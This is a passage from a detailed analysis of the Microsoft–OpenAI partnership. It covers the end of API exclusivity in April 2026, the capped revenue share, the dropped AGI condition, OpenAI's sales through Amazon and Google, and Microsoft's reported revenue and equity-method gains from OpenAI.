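Dresser described customer demand since the Amazon deal as "frankly staggering". Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) also quotes her as saying that OpenAI was working flat out to turn AWS into a "scaled distribution channel". She was a sales chief addressing her own staff, and customer enquiries may not lead to revenue. But the complaint is believable, since the UK's CMA had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier.

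The memo also showed a change in what OpenAI wanted. In 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI had complained mostly that Microsoft could not supply enough computing power. By April 2026, it could buy computing power from almost anyone, and the remaining obstacle was the limit on where it could sell.

### Microsoft's own alternatives

Microsoft had also been looking for other partners. In November 2025, the month of OpenAI's first Amazon contract, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, calls this a "mirror image" of OpenAI's move, because Anthropic had been Amazon's main AI partner. Anthropic also committed to buy a large amount of computing from Azure, so the deal resembled Microsoft's 2019 deal with OpenAI, in which Microsoft invested in the lab and rented it computing.

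By January 2026 Microsoft was selling Anthropic's models alongside OpenAI's. On an investor call that month, Nadella said more than 1,500 customers had used both companies' models on Foundry, Azure's service for building AI software (Microsoft, 2026). Researcher, an agent in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant for office work, could use either OpenAI's models or Anthropic's Claude. GitHub offered coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

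Microsoft was also developing its own models, mainly for office work, coding and security. Its superintelligence team was to be among the first users of Maia 200, a new Microsoft chip. Nadella said the chip cost over 30% less to own and run than the newest hardware in the company's data centres for the same amount of work.

Hood said Microsoft allocated GPUs first to its own Copilot products, then to research and development, and gave Azure's customers what remained. If Azure had received all the GPUs that came online in the second half of 2025, she said, it would have grown by more than 40% instead of 39%. Microsoft accepted this slightly slower growth so that its own AI teams could have more GPUs, whereas in the early years of the partnership it had taken machines away from those teams to supply OpenAI.

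Microsoft still relied on OpenAI's models. Nadella described running them for the Copilots as one of Microsoft's highest-volume workloads, and he used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to illustrate how well Maia 200 performed. Microsoft also had 15 million paid users of Microsoft 365 Copilot to serve. Claude and Microsoft's own models gave it some protection against a quarrel with OpenAI, and probably a better bargaining position, but its OpenAI licence through 2032 remained very important.

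### How much of Microsoft's future revenue depended on OpenAI

Investors were more worried about Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI as a customer. On the same call, on 28 January 2026, Hood disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's commercial remaining performance obligation, the amount business customers have contracted to pay for services not yet delivered. The total was $625 billion at the end of December, so OpenAI's portion was about $281 billion.

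Microsoft's *Investor Metrics* puts the total at $298 billion a year earlier. Hood said that the part owed by everyone except OpenAI had grown by 28%, which makes it possible to estimate how much OpenAI owed before:

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All contracted revenue | $298 billion | $625 billion |
| Owed by other customers | About $269 billion | About $344 billion |
| Owed by OpenAI | About $29 billion | About $281 billion |
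| OpenAI's share | About 10% | About 45% |

OpenAI's obligation had grown by roughly $250 billion, the same amount it committed to Azure in the October agreement. That agreement had therefore raised OpenAI's share of Microsoft's contracted revenue from a tenth to almost half. Its total obligation was more than 20 times its reported 2025 revenue of about $13 billion.

Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, told Hood that "everyone's concerned about the exposure". She answered that the other 55%, which she rounded to about $350 billion, came from a wide range of customers and industries and was larger than most competitors' totals. She also called OpenAI "a great partnership".

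That did not answer Thill's question about whether OpenAI would be able to pay. The other 55% was also more closely tied to the AI boom than Hood implied, because it included Anthropic's new commitment to Azure, as Neowin's *Microsoft's $81B quarter not enough to offset record AI spending* notes.

Hood gave a better answer to another analyst, Mark Moerdler of Bernstein, who asked how Microsoft could be sure of earning back the cost of its AI hardware. She said that Microsoft's largest customers had contracted for the GPUs for their entire useful life. These contracts protect Microsoft if demand for old chips falls, but not if a customer runs out of money. Microsoft could then use the machines itself or rent them to someone else, probably at a lower price.

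Microsoft's shares fell 6% in after-hours trading, only partly because of OpenAI. On the call, Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley attributed the fall to higher spending on data centres and slightly disappointing growth at Azure. Microsoft had spent $37.5 billion on equipment and buildings in three months, about two-thirds of it on short-lived assets, mostly GPUs and other processors.

Microsoft said its investment in OpenAI also added $7.6 billion to its net income in the quarter, about a fifth of the total. This was an accounting gain connected with the recapitalisation, and Microsoft excluded it from the adjusted figures it gave investors.

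Amazon's deal with OpenAI, announced a month later, reduced Microsoft's risk in one way and increased it in another. Amazon promised OpenAI up to $50 billion in cash, some of which could pay for Azure, but OpenAI also committed to spending another $100 billion elsewhere. OpenAI needed far more revenue to pay both companies, and many of the businesses that might provide it were Amazon's customers. Microsoft could keep some of those sales for Azure by enforcing API exclusivity, but doing so would make it harder for OpenAI to pay the $281 billion it owed Microsoft.

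## The agreement of April 2026

On 27 April 2026 Microsoft gave up API exclusivity and accepted a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology. This ended the argument over the Amazon deal, because OpenAI no longer had to show that a product was "stateful" before selling it on another company's cloud. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published the same short summary of the new terms but kept the contract itself private. The summary has five points:

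| Subject | From October 2025 | From 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI can sell | API products only on Azure, except for US national security customers; other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud, but first on Azure, with one exception |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, and exclusive until AGI or through 2030 | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Reportedly 20% of its sales of OpenAI's models | None |
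| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Reportedly 20% of its revenue, until AGI or through 2030 | The same percentage through 2030, whatever OpenAI's technical progress, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's shares in OpenAI | About 27% when the agreement was signed | Microsoft remains a major shareholder |

The last point changed nothing, since Microsoft simply kept its shares.

The companies also called Microsoft OpenAI's "primary cloud partner". They had used "primary" in 2016, when OpenAI could run its work on any cloud. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) says that Azure will keep this status until 2032, but the companies gave that date only for the licence and gave no end date for Azure's status.

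### What OpenAI could now sell, and to whom

Amazon could now run OpenAI's models on its own machines and sell access to them through its customers' Amazon accounts. Two months earlier, OpenAI and Microsoft had said that any stateless API calls from OpenAI's work with Amazon would go to Azure. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI could now run its services on Amazon's cloud without the technical modifications the old deal had required. Amazon's Andy Jassy wrote the same day that AWS would offer OpenAI's models directly to developers "in the coming weeks".

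The April 2026 agreement let OpenAI sell its strongest models through another company's API service, which it could previously do only for national security customers. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, thought Microsoft seemed to be approving what was already happening, since OpenAI had deals with both Amazon and Google. This understates the change, because in the Google deal OpenAI was renting machines, which it had been free to do since January 2025 whenever Microsoft turned down the work.

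Microsoft could lift only its own restrictions, however. OpenAI had already made Amazon the exclusive outside distributor of Frontier, its agent platform. Google still could not sell Frontier unless Amazon agreed to change that.

Because Microsoft's licence is now non-exclusive, OpenAI could do more than sell its models on any cloud. It could also give another company the kind of rights Microsoft has, for example by letting Google build an OpenAI model into its office software. SiliconANGLE pointed out that such technology-sharing deals could bring OpenAI new revenue. They would also give competitors its models, so OpenAI might prefer to sell access without sharing the models themselves.

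Microsoft kept all its rights to use the models, which last through 2032, but lost the power to stop others from getting the same rights. By Nadella's account, that power would have lasted through 2030 at the latest. *An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), an analyst's note from the research firm PitchBook, mistakenly says that the exclusive licence ends after 2032. The exclusivity ended in April 2026, and only the licence continues.

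### "Cannot and chooses not to"

OpenAI's products must launch on Azure before any other cloud, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support the features they need. Many reports changed the "and" to "or". The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* has "cannot or chooses not to", and Foley wrote "unable or unwilling". With "or", OpenAI could launch on another cloud first even if only one of the two conditions were met.

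Suppose OpenAI has built an agent service that needs a feature Azure lacks, and wants to launch it on Amazon's cloud next month:

| Microsoft's position | If the word is "and" | If the word is "or" |
|---|---|---|
| It can add the feature and wants to | Azure comes first | Azure comes first |
| It can add the feature but refuses | Azure still comes first | OpenAI can launch on Amazon first |
| It wants to add the feature but cannot yet | Azure still comes first | OpenAI can launch on Amazon first |
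| It cannot add the feature and does not want to | OpenAI can launch on Amazon first | OpenAI can launch on Amazon first |

If "and" has its usual meaning, then in the two middle cases OpenAI would have to launch first on a cloud that did not support its product. Microsoft could keep the service off Amazon by refusing to add a feature that it was able to add, or by saying for months that its engineers were working on it. This would give Microsoft something close to a veto, although the companies described the agreement as "grounded in flexibility".

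With "or", Azure would keep its priority only while Microsoft was both able and willing to support the product. That is a more natural commercial arrangement, but it would let OpenAI avoid launching on Azure first. OpenAI could design a service that depends on something only Amazon has, such as the Trainium chip, and then launch it first on Amazon's cloud because Microsoft could not support it.

A third possibility, probably the closest to what the companies intended, is that OpenAI can skip Azure only if Azure lacks a feature and Microsoft, when asked, decides not to build it. "Cannot" would then describe Azure as it stands, and "chooses not to" would describe Microsoft's answer. OpenAI could not skip Azure just because it was a few weeks behind, but it would not have to hold back a product that Microsoft had no plans to support. This would resemble the right of first refusal that Microsoft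 gave up in October 2025, but for product launches instead of new data centres. It would also need a deadline for Microsoft's answer, and the companies did not mention one.

Both companies' websites carry the same text, including the "and". That rules out a typing error on one site, but not a sloppy phrase in the shared draft. The contract may be more precise.

"First" is just as vague, because the companies gave no minimum lead for Azure. OpenAI's existing models were already on Azure, so Amazon could plan to sell them at once. For a new model, OpenAI might satisfy the rule by launching on Azure an hour before Amazon. If the agreement required a six-month lead, Microsoft would keep much of the value of API exclusivity, because customers want the newest model and a six-month-old one may already have a successor.

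### The payments in each direction

Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its sales of OpenAI's models. If a customer spends $100 on those models through Azure, Microsoft keeps all $100, up from $80. If the customer spends the $100 directly with OpenAI, OpenAI still pays Microsoft $20.

The companies again did not state the percentage. According to Quartz (2026), a source with knowledge of the deal told CNBC it was still 20%. The revenue share already covered sales through other clouds, and the companies announced no change to that. Microsoft therefore probably also collects a share of what OpenAI earns on Amazon's cloud, at least until OpenAI reaches the cap.

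Microsoft's executives described the new arrangement on a call with investors on 29 April (Microsoft, 2026). Nadella said Microsoft had a leading model "royalty free" until 2032 and that "we fully plan to exploit it". Hood said the intellectual property from Microsoft's partnerships was free "for a long time" and helped its profit margins. It is free only in that Microsoft no longer pays for each sale. Microsoft committed $13 billion to OpenAI partly to get the licence, and it still pays for the computing that runs the models.

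Microsoft's saving is modest for a company of its size. Leaked figures and press reports suggest that it owed OpenAI about $405 million for the first half of 2025. At that rate, it would save a little over $800 million a year, or about $3.8 billion between the agreement and the end of 2030. The saving will be larger if Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models grow.

### The $38 billion cap

OpenAI could save much more. On 11 May Reuters reported that the cap was $38 billion, citing The Information, which relied on one person with knowledge of the arrangement. Reuters could not immediately verify the number, and neither company had announced a cap figure.

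At a 20% rate, OpenAI reaches the $38 billion cap after $190 billion of revenue and pays nothing on revenue beyond that.

The Information also reported that, without a cap, OpenAI could have owed Microsoft as much as $135 billion through 2030 if it met its long-term revenue goals. Subtracting $38 billion gives the $97 billion saving in the article's headline. But at 20%, payments of $135 billion would require revenue of $675 billion. If OpenAI earned all of that from 2026 to 2030, it would average $135 billion a year, about ten times its reported revenue in 2025. Rolfes puts the uncapped payments at $108 billion to $135 billion, and the saving at $70 billion to $97 billion.

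The saving depends almost entirely on how well OpenAI does:

| OpenAI's total revenue covered by the agreement | Owed without a cap | Owed with the cap | Saving | Average rate paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion | None | 20% |
| $190 billion | $38 billion | $38 billion | None | 20% |
| $300 billion | $60 billion | $38 billion | $22 billion | 12.7% |
| $540 billion | $108 billion | $38 billion | $70 billion | 7.0% |
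| $675 billion | $135 billion | $38 billion | $97 billion | 5.6% |

OpenAI could therefore save up to $97 billion if it met very ambitious goals, but it would save nothing if its revenue stayed below $190 billion. Like the cap on Microsoft's profits that existed before October 2025, this cap would take effect only if OpenAI became extremely successful.

The companies have not disclosed whether payments OpenAI made before April count towards the cap, and it is also unclear from Reuters' account of The Information's report. Counting them would bring the cap closer by only about a year of revenue at OpenAI's 2026 pace. OpenAI's reported revenue was about $2 billion in 2023, $3.7 billion in 2024, $13 billion in 2025 and, according to Rolfes, $5.7 billion in the first three months of 2026. That totals $24.4 billion, and a 20% share of it is about $4.9 billion. If that amount counts, OpenAI had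 about $33 billion left to pay and would reach the cap after a further $166 billion of revenue, rather than the full $190 billion.

Rolfes expects OpenAI to reach the cap around 2028, but that is hard to reconcile with the revenue figures in the same note, about $30 billion for 2026 and $62 billion for 2028. Even if OpenAI also earned $62 billion in 2027, its revenue for the three years would be $154 billion. It would owe Microsoft about $31 billion, or less than $35 billion including the payments for 2023 to 2025. Those figures make 2029 more likely. OpenAI could reach the cap in 2028 if its revenue came closer to its own projections.

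The note also estimates that Microsoft received only 5% of OpenAI's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, because of the cap. But the quarter ended before the companies announced the agreement, and a cap does not lower the rate until payments reach it. The 5% looks more like an average over the whole period, similar to the 5.6% in the table.

The timing of OpenAI's payments is also unclear. The October agreement had slowed them, and the companies did not say in April whether that schedule still applied. OpenAI could owe Microsoft the full $38 billion some time before it finishes paying.

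A fixed maximum is useful to a company that wants to sell shares to the public. Palyekar reported that some OpenAI executives thought the company could list as soon as the end of 2026, and that the cap could help it make a stronger long-term case to investors. An investor estimating OpenAI's profits for 2030 no longer has to subtract a fifth of all its sales for Microsoft. Profits for 2031 are harder to estimate because, as Rolfes notes, the companies have not disclosed terms for any payments after 2030, when the revenue share may end.

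### What became of the AGI condition

OpenAI's payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to the companies. Under the previous terms, the payments would have ended once an expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI. As recently as 27 February, Microsoft and OpenAI had said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged.

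Willison, who traced the clause's wording from 2019 onwards, concluded that it was now dead but made clear that this was his own inference. Foley read the phrase the same way, and Ars Technica called it an "apparent reference" to the clause. They had to infer this because neither company's announcement mentions AGI, as *Microsoft, OpenAI change contract terms–again* (2026) points out.

The inference is sound for the payments, and also for Microsoft's exclusive rights, since AGI would have ended those rights and they no longer exist. But other October terms also depended on AGI, including Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods, the compute thresholds on Microsoft's own AGI work, and the safety guardrails on models built after AGI. The companies did not mention these terms in April.

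The research methods matter most to Microsoft. The April announcement says that Microsoft will "continue to have a license to OpenAI IP for models and products". This could mean that the research rights have ended, or that they continue on the October terms and the companies saw no need to repeat them. Two days later, Nadella told investors that Microsoft had "all the IP rights" until 2032. Taken literally, that would include research and extend the rights two years beyond the October agreement. But he was giving a quick answer to an analyst, and his wording is too loose to establish whether Microsoft kept the research rights.

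If the October terms survive, the expert panel would still review any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. If the panel agreed, Microsoft would lose access to new research methods but could train larger models with the OpenAI technology it still had. Much less money would depend on the decision, because OpenAI can already sell its API on Amazon's cloud and can no longer end its payments by declaring AGI.

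The April agreement left neither company with a large financial reason to argue about what counts as AGI. Quartz explained the change by saying that Microsoft no longer needed to assess whether OpenAI had reached AGI, but the October agreement never gave Microsoft that job.

### Did the agreement simplify the partnership?

The companies said that it did. One way to check is to count the conditions in their public statements before and after, where a condition is anything that limits what one company can do or that sets the terms of a right or a payment:

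| What happened in April 2026 | Conditions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Microsoft's exclusive licence; API exclusivity; its exception for national security customers; the rule that API products made with other companies run on Azure; AGI as an end date for exclusivity; AGI as an end date for OpenAI's payments; Microsoft's own payments | 7 |
| Kept | The licence to models and products ends after 2032; OpenAI pays the same percentage; OpenAI's payments end after 2030 | 3 |
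| Added | The total cap; Azure first; the exception when Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support a product | 3 |
| Not mentioned | Verification of AGI by a panel; the end date for research rights; guardrails on later models; the exclusion of consumer hardware; compute thresholds; capability criteria for open-weight models; the slower payment schedule; the $250 billion of Azure purchases | 8 |

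The number of conditions fell from 18 to between six and 14, depending on how much of the last row still applies. Dividing the terms differently would change these totals, but would probably still show that the agreement is simpler, though perhaps not by as much as a five-point summary suggests.

At least one of the unmentioned conditions, OpenAI's $250 billion order from Microsoft, almost certainly survived. On the call of 29 April, an analyst asked Hood what had changed financially, and she named only the predictability of OpenAI's payments and the end of Microsoft's payments to OpenAI. She is unlikely to have left out the loss of such a large order. Nadella also described OpenAI as a large customer that Microsoft wanted to "serve well".

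The count understates the agreement's effect because it treats all conditions as equal, and the ones removed had caused most of the trouble. Altman and Nadella had disagreed in public about what an API product was, and Microsoft had reportedly considered suing over whether a service with a memory was covered. Sales and payments no longer depend on how an API product, a stateless call or AGI is defined, so the companies' claim is fair for those parts. It is weaker for technology rights, where outsiders cannot tell which of the October terms still apply. The rule about launching first on Azure could also lead to new arguments of the same kind.

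### Who gained

Several accounts describe the agreement as a swap. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) says that Microsoft gave up its exclusivity in exchange for no longer paying OpenAI a share of its sales. If that were the whole exchange, Microsoft would have made a poor bargain, since it saved perhaps $800 million a year but also accepted a cap that could cost it tens of billions of dollars.

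The end of the AGI condition makes the bargain look better for Microsoft. The April agreement capped OpenAI's payments, which previously had no announced limit, but it also removed the possibility that they would stop early. If the panel had verified AGI in 2028, after OpenAI had earned $150 billion that counted towards the cap, Microsoft would have received $30 billion under the old terms. Under the new ones it could still collect the full $38 billion. Microsoft loses from the change only if OpenAI would have earned more than $190 billion by 2030 without a verified declaration of AGI. In that case Microsoft would own a large part of a very successful company. At 27%, before any dilution, its indirect interest in a $97 billion saving by OpenAI would be about $26 billion.

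Microsoft's lost exclusivity is harder to value. For about three years, Microsoft was the only cloud company that could resell OpenAI's models to businesses, yet The Information found that businesses bought more access directly from OpenAI than from Microsoft over that time. But API exclusivity also meant that OpenAI's direct API sales ran on Azure, so Microsoft earned computing fees whichever company made the sale. Amazon and Google can now compete for those fees.

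Losing some of OpenAI's business may not hurt Microsoft much at first, because Azure was already short of capacity. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told investors that the company expected the shortage to last at least through 2026. Analysts at Barclays, quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI breaks off Microsoft exclusivity to free up path for Amazon, Google* (2026), called the deal positive for both companies. They said Microsoft would not have to build all the data centres OpenAI needed and could use the capital for its Copilot products and other cloud customers. This argument will weaken if Microsoft catches up with demand and has spare capacity.

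Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson said the agreement was "essential" to OpenAI's success with large companies. He said customers of Amazon's and Google's clouds would now be more likely to consider OpenAI alongside Anthropic, whose models they could already buy there. His view agrees with Dresser's memo to OpenAI's staff two weeks earlier. David Berry, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, saw a disadvantage for OpenAI. He told Foley that Microsoft can now choose the best models from any developer, while OpenAI "has to be the best of the best to attract cloud providers". Nadella said the number of Microsoft customers using both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on Foundry had already doubled in three months.

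Alastair Woolcock of the research firm Gartner called the agreement a "controlled concession" by Microsoft and a "liberation event" for OpenAI. The first description is more accurate, because OpenAI still has to launch on Azure first, pay Microsoft a fifth of its revenue until the payments reach the cap, and buy $250 billion of Microsoft's services. But OpenAI won the most important thing it asked for and gave up relatively little.

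Reuters noted that the end of exclusivity could also help Microsoft answer antitrust concerns in the UK, the US and Europe. In 2024 the European Commission had asked whether the partnership's exclusivity clauses harmed competitors. Microsoft can now reply that the main clauses no longer exist, though it would still have to answer for the years when they were in force.

Investors' first reaction was negative and brief. Microsoft's shares fell 1.3% on the news but were up 0.30% by midday, according to Reuters, with Alphabet up 2.3% and Amazon down 0.73%. An earlier version of the Reuters story, *Microsoft Reaches End of Exclusive Access to OpenAI Technology* (2026), put Microsoft's fall at nearly 3%, and some accounts rely on that figure. The Next Web used it to argue that investors saw the deal as bad for Microsoft and good for its competitors. The midday prices do not support this, especially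 as Amazon was down despite having the most obvious new product to sell. All three companies were also due to report their results two days later, so investors had other reasons to trade.

Businesses were likely to react more slowly than investors. Noah Kenney, a consultant at Digital 520, said that for companies that avoided Azure, OpenAI had only now become a realistic first choice on their preferred cloud. But they would still have to connect their data, complete compliance reviews and go through purchasing, so he expected the practical effects to lag the agreement by several quarters.

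## Sales, payments and litigation after exclusivity, May to December 2026

Amazon began offering OpenAI's strongest models on 28 April 2026, the day after exclusivity ended, in a limited preview for selected customers. OpenAI listed three products in the preview: its models, including GPT-5.5, then its best; Codex, its coding agent; and Bedrock Managed Agents, a service for running agents on Amazon's cloud. The third looks very much like the kind of product Microsoft had considered suing over in March.

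All AWS customers could buy GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Codex from 1 June, according to *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026). InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that customers call the models through OpenAI's Responses API. Five weeks earlier, only Azure could host ordinary API access like this for most customers. Amazon later added the three GPT-5.6 models.

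Amazon charges the same prices as OpenAI for the models, and spending on them counts towards a customer's existing commitments to AWS, according to Amazon (2026). Large companies often promise a cloud provider a minimum amount of spending in return for a discount, and pay the difference if they fall short. For example, a bank that has promised AWS $10 million this year but is on course to spend only $9 million would still owe Amazon the missing $1 million if it bought $1 million of GPT-5.5 directly from OpenAI. Buying the same amount through Bedrock would meet the commitment and save the bank $1 million.

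Google followed in October. Google Cloud said it was now the only very large cloud company to offer all three leading closed models, evidently meaning OpenAI's, Anthropic's Claude and its own Gemini. Google has an advantage in that comparison because it decides who else may sell Gemini. More important for OpenAI, businesses could now buy its models on each of the three biggest clouds.

### Have customers moved?

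The evidence so far is thin. Autodesk, which makes design software, commented in OpenAI's announcement of general sales on AWS, but said only that its teams were "evaluating" how the models could help. The comment shows interest, but Autodesk may already have been using OpenAI's models.

Azure's results show no sign of customers leaving. Its revenue grew by 43% in the quarter to June 2026 (Microsoft, 2026), compared with 39% in the quarter to December. But Amazon's general sales covered only the last month of the June quarter. Azure was also short of capacity, so Microsoft could rent a departing customer's machines to another customer. Kenney, the consultant who predicted in April that the practical effects would take several quarters to appear, could still be right.

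### Did the contract change again?

OpenAI and Microsoft probably did not amend their contract again in July 2026, although some coverage late that month presented the April terms as new. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to June, says that the companies extended their partnership in October 2025 and April 2026, and mentions no later agreement. Google's launch in October 2026 did not require a new agreement, because the April terms already let OpenAI sell on any cloud.

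The annual report also says that Microsoft can still use OpenAI's intellectual property, "including models and infrastructure", for its own products. The April summary left it unclear whether Microsoft had kept its access to OpenAI's research methods. The new wording does not mention these methods, but the word "including" means they could still be covered.

### The $24.1 billion

Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, about 7% of its total revenue of $331.8 billion. The figure includes OpenAI's purchases, mostly of computing, and its revenue-share payments. Microsoft had not stated the amount before, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*.

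Microsoft attributed the disclosure to accounting rules that require companies to report their dealings with "related parties". OpenAI counts as one because of the size of Microsoft's stake. That does not explain the timing, since Microsoft had been reporting its share of OpenAI's losses for years. The Next Web reports that Olga Usvyatsky, an accounting researcher, suggested OpenAI's plans to go public may have influenced the timing. The size of the sum may also have made it harder to leave out.

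KeyBanc analyst Jackson Ader wanted to know how much of the money came from services, which he would view more favourably than a return on Microsoft's investment. Microsoft did not say, but press reports of OpenAI's revenue allow a rough estimate. OpenAI took in about $8.7 billion in the second half of 2025 and $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If it took in another $6 billion between April and June, its revenue for Microsoft's financial year was about $20 billion, and a 20% share would be about $4 billion. The other $20 billion, more than four-fifths of the total, would then be payment for services.

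Azure's revenue passed $100 billion for the first time that year, so OpenAI probably accounted for almost a fifth of it.

OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June. That was a quarter of the year's revenue from OpenAI, but less than two months of revenue at the following quarter's pace, because OpenAI's bills were rising quickly. Some of the balance may be revenue share that was not yet due, since the October 2025 agreement spread those payments over a longer period.

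Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it committed to OpenAI, only about $0.3 billion more than by the end of September 2025. The "circular spending" that the FTC's staff had warned about was much more typical of the partnership's early years than of 2026, when OpenAI paid Microsoft mainly with money from customers and other investors. Those investors now included Amazon, so some of the circular spending may have moved to a different cloud company.

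In the three months to September 2026, the first full quarter after general sales began on Amazon's cloud, Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI reached $10 billion. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, takes the figure from Microsoft's quarterly filing and puts it at about 11% of the company's revenue. The $10 billion was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences for PCs and Surface devices, and about two-thirds above the quarterly average for the previous year.

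OpenAI's freedom to sell elsewhere had therefore not reduced what it paid Microsoft. A reduction so soon would have been surprising, because OpenAI still had to meet its $250 billion Azure commitment. Even if all $10 billion a quarter counted towards that commitment, OpenAI would need more than six years to meet it.

### Where the 70% estimate comes from

Bloomberg estimated that OpenAI supplied more than half of Microsoft's AI revenue in the year to June, and probably about 70%. Microsoft did not report its total AI revenue, so Bloomberg had to estimate it. The Next Web at one point attributes the OpenAI share to the filing, but the filing gives only the $24.1 billion.

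On the investor call of 29 April, Nadella said that Microsoft's AI business had passed an annual rate of $37 billion, up 123% from a year earlier, according to Microsoft's transcript. An annual rate is what a business would earn in a year at its current size. Because the AI business was growing fast, it had earned less than that rate in the earlier months of the financial year. Starting from that rate, Bloomberg assumed steady growth of 123% a year and estimated about $34 billion for the 12 months, according to its method as quoted in Zitron's *Microsoft Disclosures Suggest OpenAI Sales Account For Around 70%*. Dividing $24.1 billion by $34 billion gives 71%.

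The result changes if the assumptions do:

| Assumption | Microsoft's AI revenue | OpenAI's part of it |
|---|---|---|
| $37 billion was the average rate for January to March (matches Bloomberg's result) | $34 billion | 71% |
| $37 billion was the rate reached at the end of March | $31 billion | 78% |
| The AI business earned $37 billion over the whole year | $37 billion | 65% |
| As in the first row, but "AI business" leaves out about $4 billion of revenue share | $34 billion | 59% |

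The last row matters most because Microsoft has not said whether its "AI business" includes the revenue share. That category could also exclude the ordinary storage and processors that OpenAI rents. OpenAI still supplies well over half of the total under each of these assumptions, so Bloomberg's cautious wording is sound.

Zitron, a persistent critic of AI spending, went much too far in concluding that Microsoft had spent $270 billion on equipment and buildings since 2022 "to prop up a single client". Microsoft's whole cloud business, which uses many of the same data centres, took in $214.4 billion in the year to June, about nine times what OpenAI paid. Zitron's point about risk is stronger. If OpenAI could not pay, Microsoft would lose most of its AI revenue and have to find other customers for a great many GPUs.

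### Why a witness gave a much smaller number

Testimony at Musk's trial in spring 2026 put the amount that Microsoft had collected from the partnership at about $9.5 billion. A few months later, Microsoft reported $24.1 billion for a single year. The figures measure different things over different periods:

| Amount | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $1.36 billion | January 2024 to September 2025 | Revenue share paid to Microsoft, after subtracting what it owed OpenAI (leaked documents) |
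| About $9.5 billion | From the start of the partnership to a date before the trial | Money collected by Microsoft (testimony) |
| $24.1 billion | July 2025 to June 2026 | Revenue recorded by Microsoft, whether or not OpenAI had paid yet |
| $6.0 billion | On 30 June 2026 | Amount OpenAI still owed |
| $10 billion | July to September 2026 | Revenue recorded by Microsoft |

The $9.5 billion given in testimony must include at least some payments for computing, because OpenAI's revenue share payments for 2023 to March 2026 come to only about $4.9 billion at a 20% rate.

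The $9.5 billion is also too small to be everything Microsoft had earned by the time of the trial. If revenue in the quarter to June 2026 was no higher than the next quarter's $10 billion, Microsoft had recorded at least $14 billion between July 2025 and March 2026, on top of its revenue from earlier years. Late payment could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. The most likely explanation is that the $9.5 billion covers a period that ended earlier, before OpenAI's spending on Azure grew so quickly.

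The $9.5 billion and $24.1 billion figures are both revenue, so neither shows whether Microsoft has recovered the $11.9 billion it has paid into OpenAI. Microsoft had to buy chips, buildings and electricity to earn most of that revenue, and it does not publish its profit on OpenAI's business.

### How a smaller stake produced a gain

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI fell from about 27% in October 2025 to about 25% by June 2026. Microsoft recorded $6.5 billion of net gains from its investment over the full financial year, or $5.0 billion after tax. Its annual report attributes the gains mainly to dilution, the reduction in Microsoft's percentage when OpenAI issued shares to others.

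This seems backwards, but it follows from how Microsoft values the stake. Microsoft uses the equity method, which ignores the market price of OpenAI's shares. It looks instead at OpenAI's book value, meaning the recorded value of what the company owns minus what it owes. A simplified example with invented numbers shows what happens when a new investor arrives:

1. OpenAI has a book value of $10 billion and 100 shares. Microsoft owns 30 of them, so it records its stake at 30% of $10 billion, or $3 billion.
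2. A new investor pays OpenAI $20 billion in cash for 10 new shares.
3. OpenAI's book value rises to $30 billion, and it now has 110 shares. Microsoft still owns 30, which is 27.3%.
4. Microsoft records its stake at 27.3% of $30 billion, or $8.2 billion. It reports a gain of $5.2 billion.

Microsoft records a gain without selling anything or receiving cash, because the newcomer paid $2 billion a share when the book value was $0.1 billion, and all the shareholders now own part of that cash. If the newcomer had paid less than book value, Microsoft would have recorded a loss.

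The real calculation is more complicated because Microsoft's rights in a liquidation differ from its percentage of the shares. Each period, Microsoft works out what it would receive if OpenAI sold everything at book value and divided the proceeds, and then records the change. OpenAI's losses reduce that amount, and new money raises it. The two effects are easy to see in the quarterly figures:

| Quarter | Effect on Microsoft's net income, after tax |
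|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | Loss of $3.1 billion |
| October to December 2025 | Gain of $7.6 billion |
| January to March 2026 | Loss of $14 million |
| April to June 2026 | Gain of $480 million |
| Full year | Gain of $5.0 billion |

The first figure comes from the trade publication RCP (2025) and the others from Microsoft's results. OpenAI completed its recapitalisation in the second of these quarters, which explains the large gain. In the next two quarters, cash from new investors probably offset most of Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses.

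On this measure, Microsoft made a net gain of only about $0.3 billion before tax on the investment over the three years, because losses of $1.5 billion and $4.8 billion in the first two years offset most of the gain in the third.

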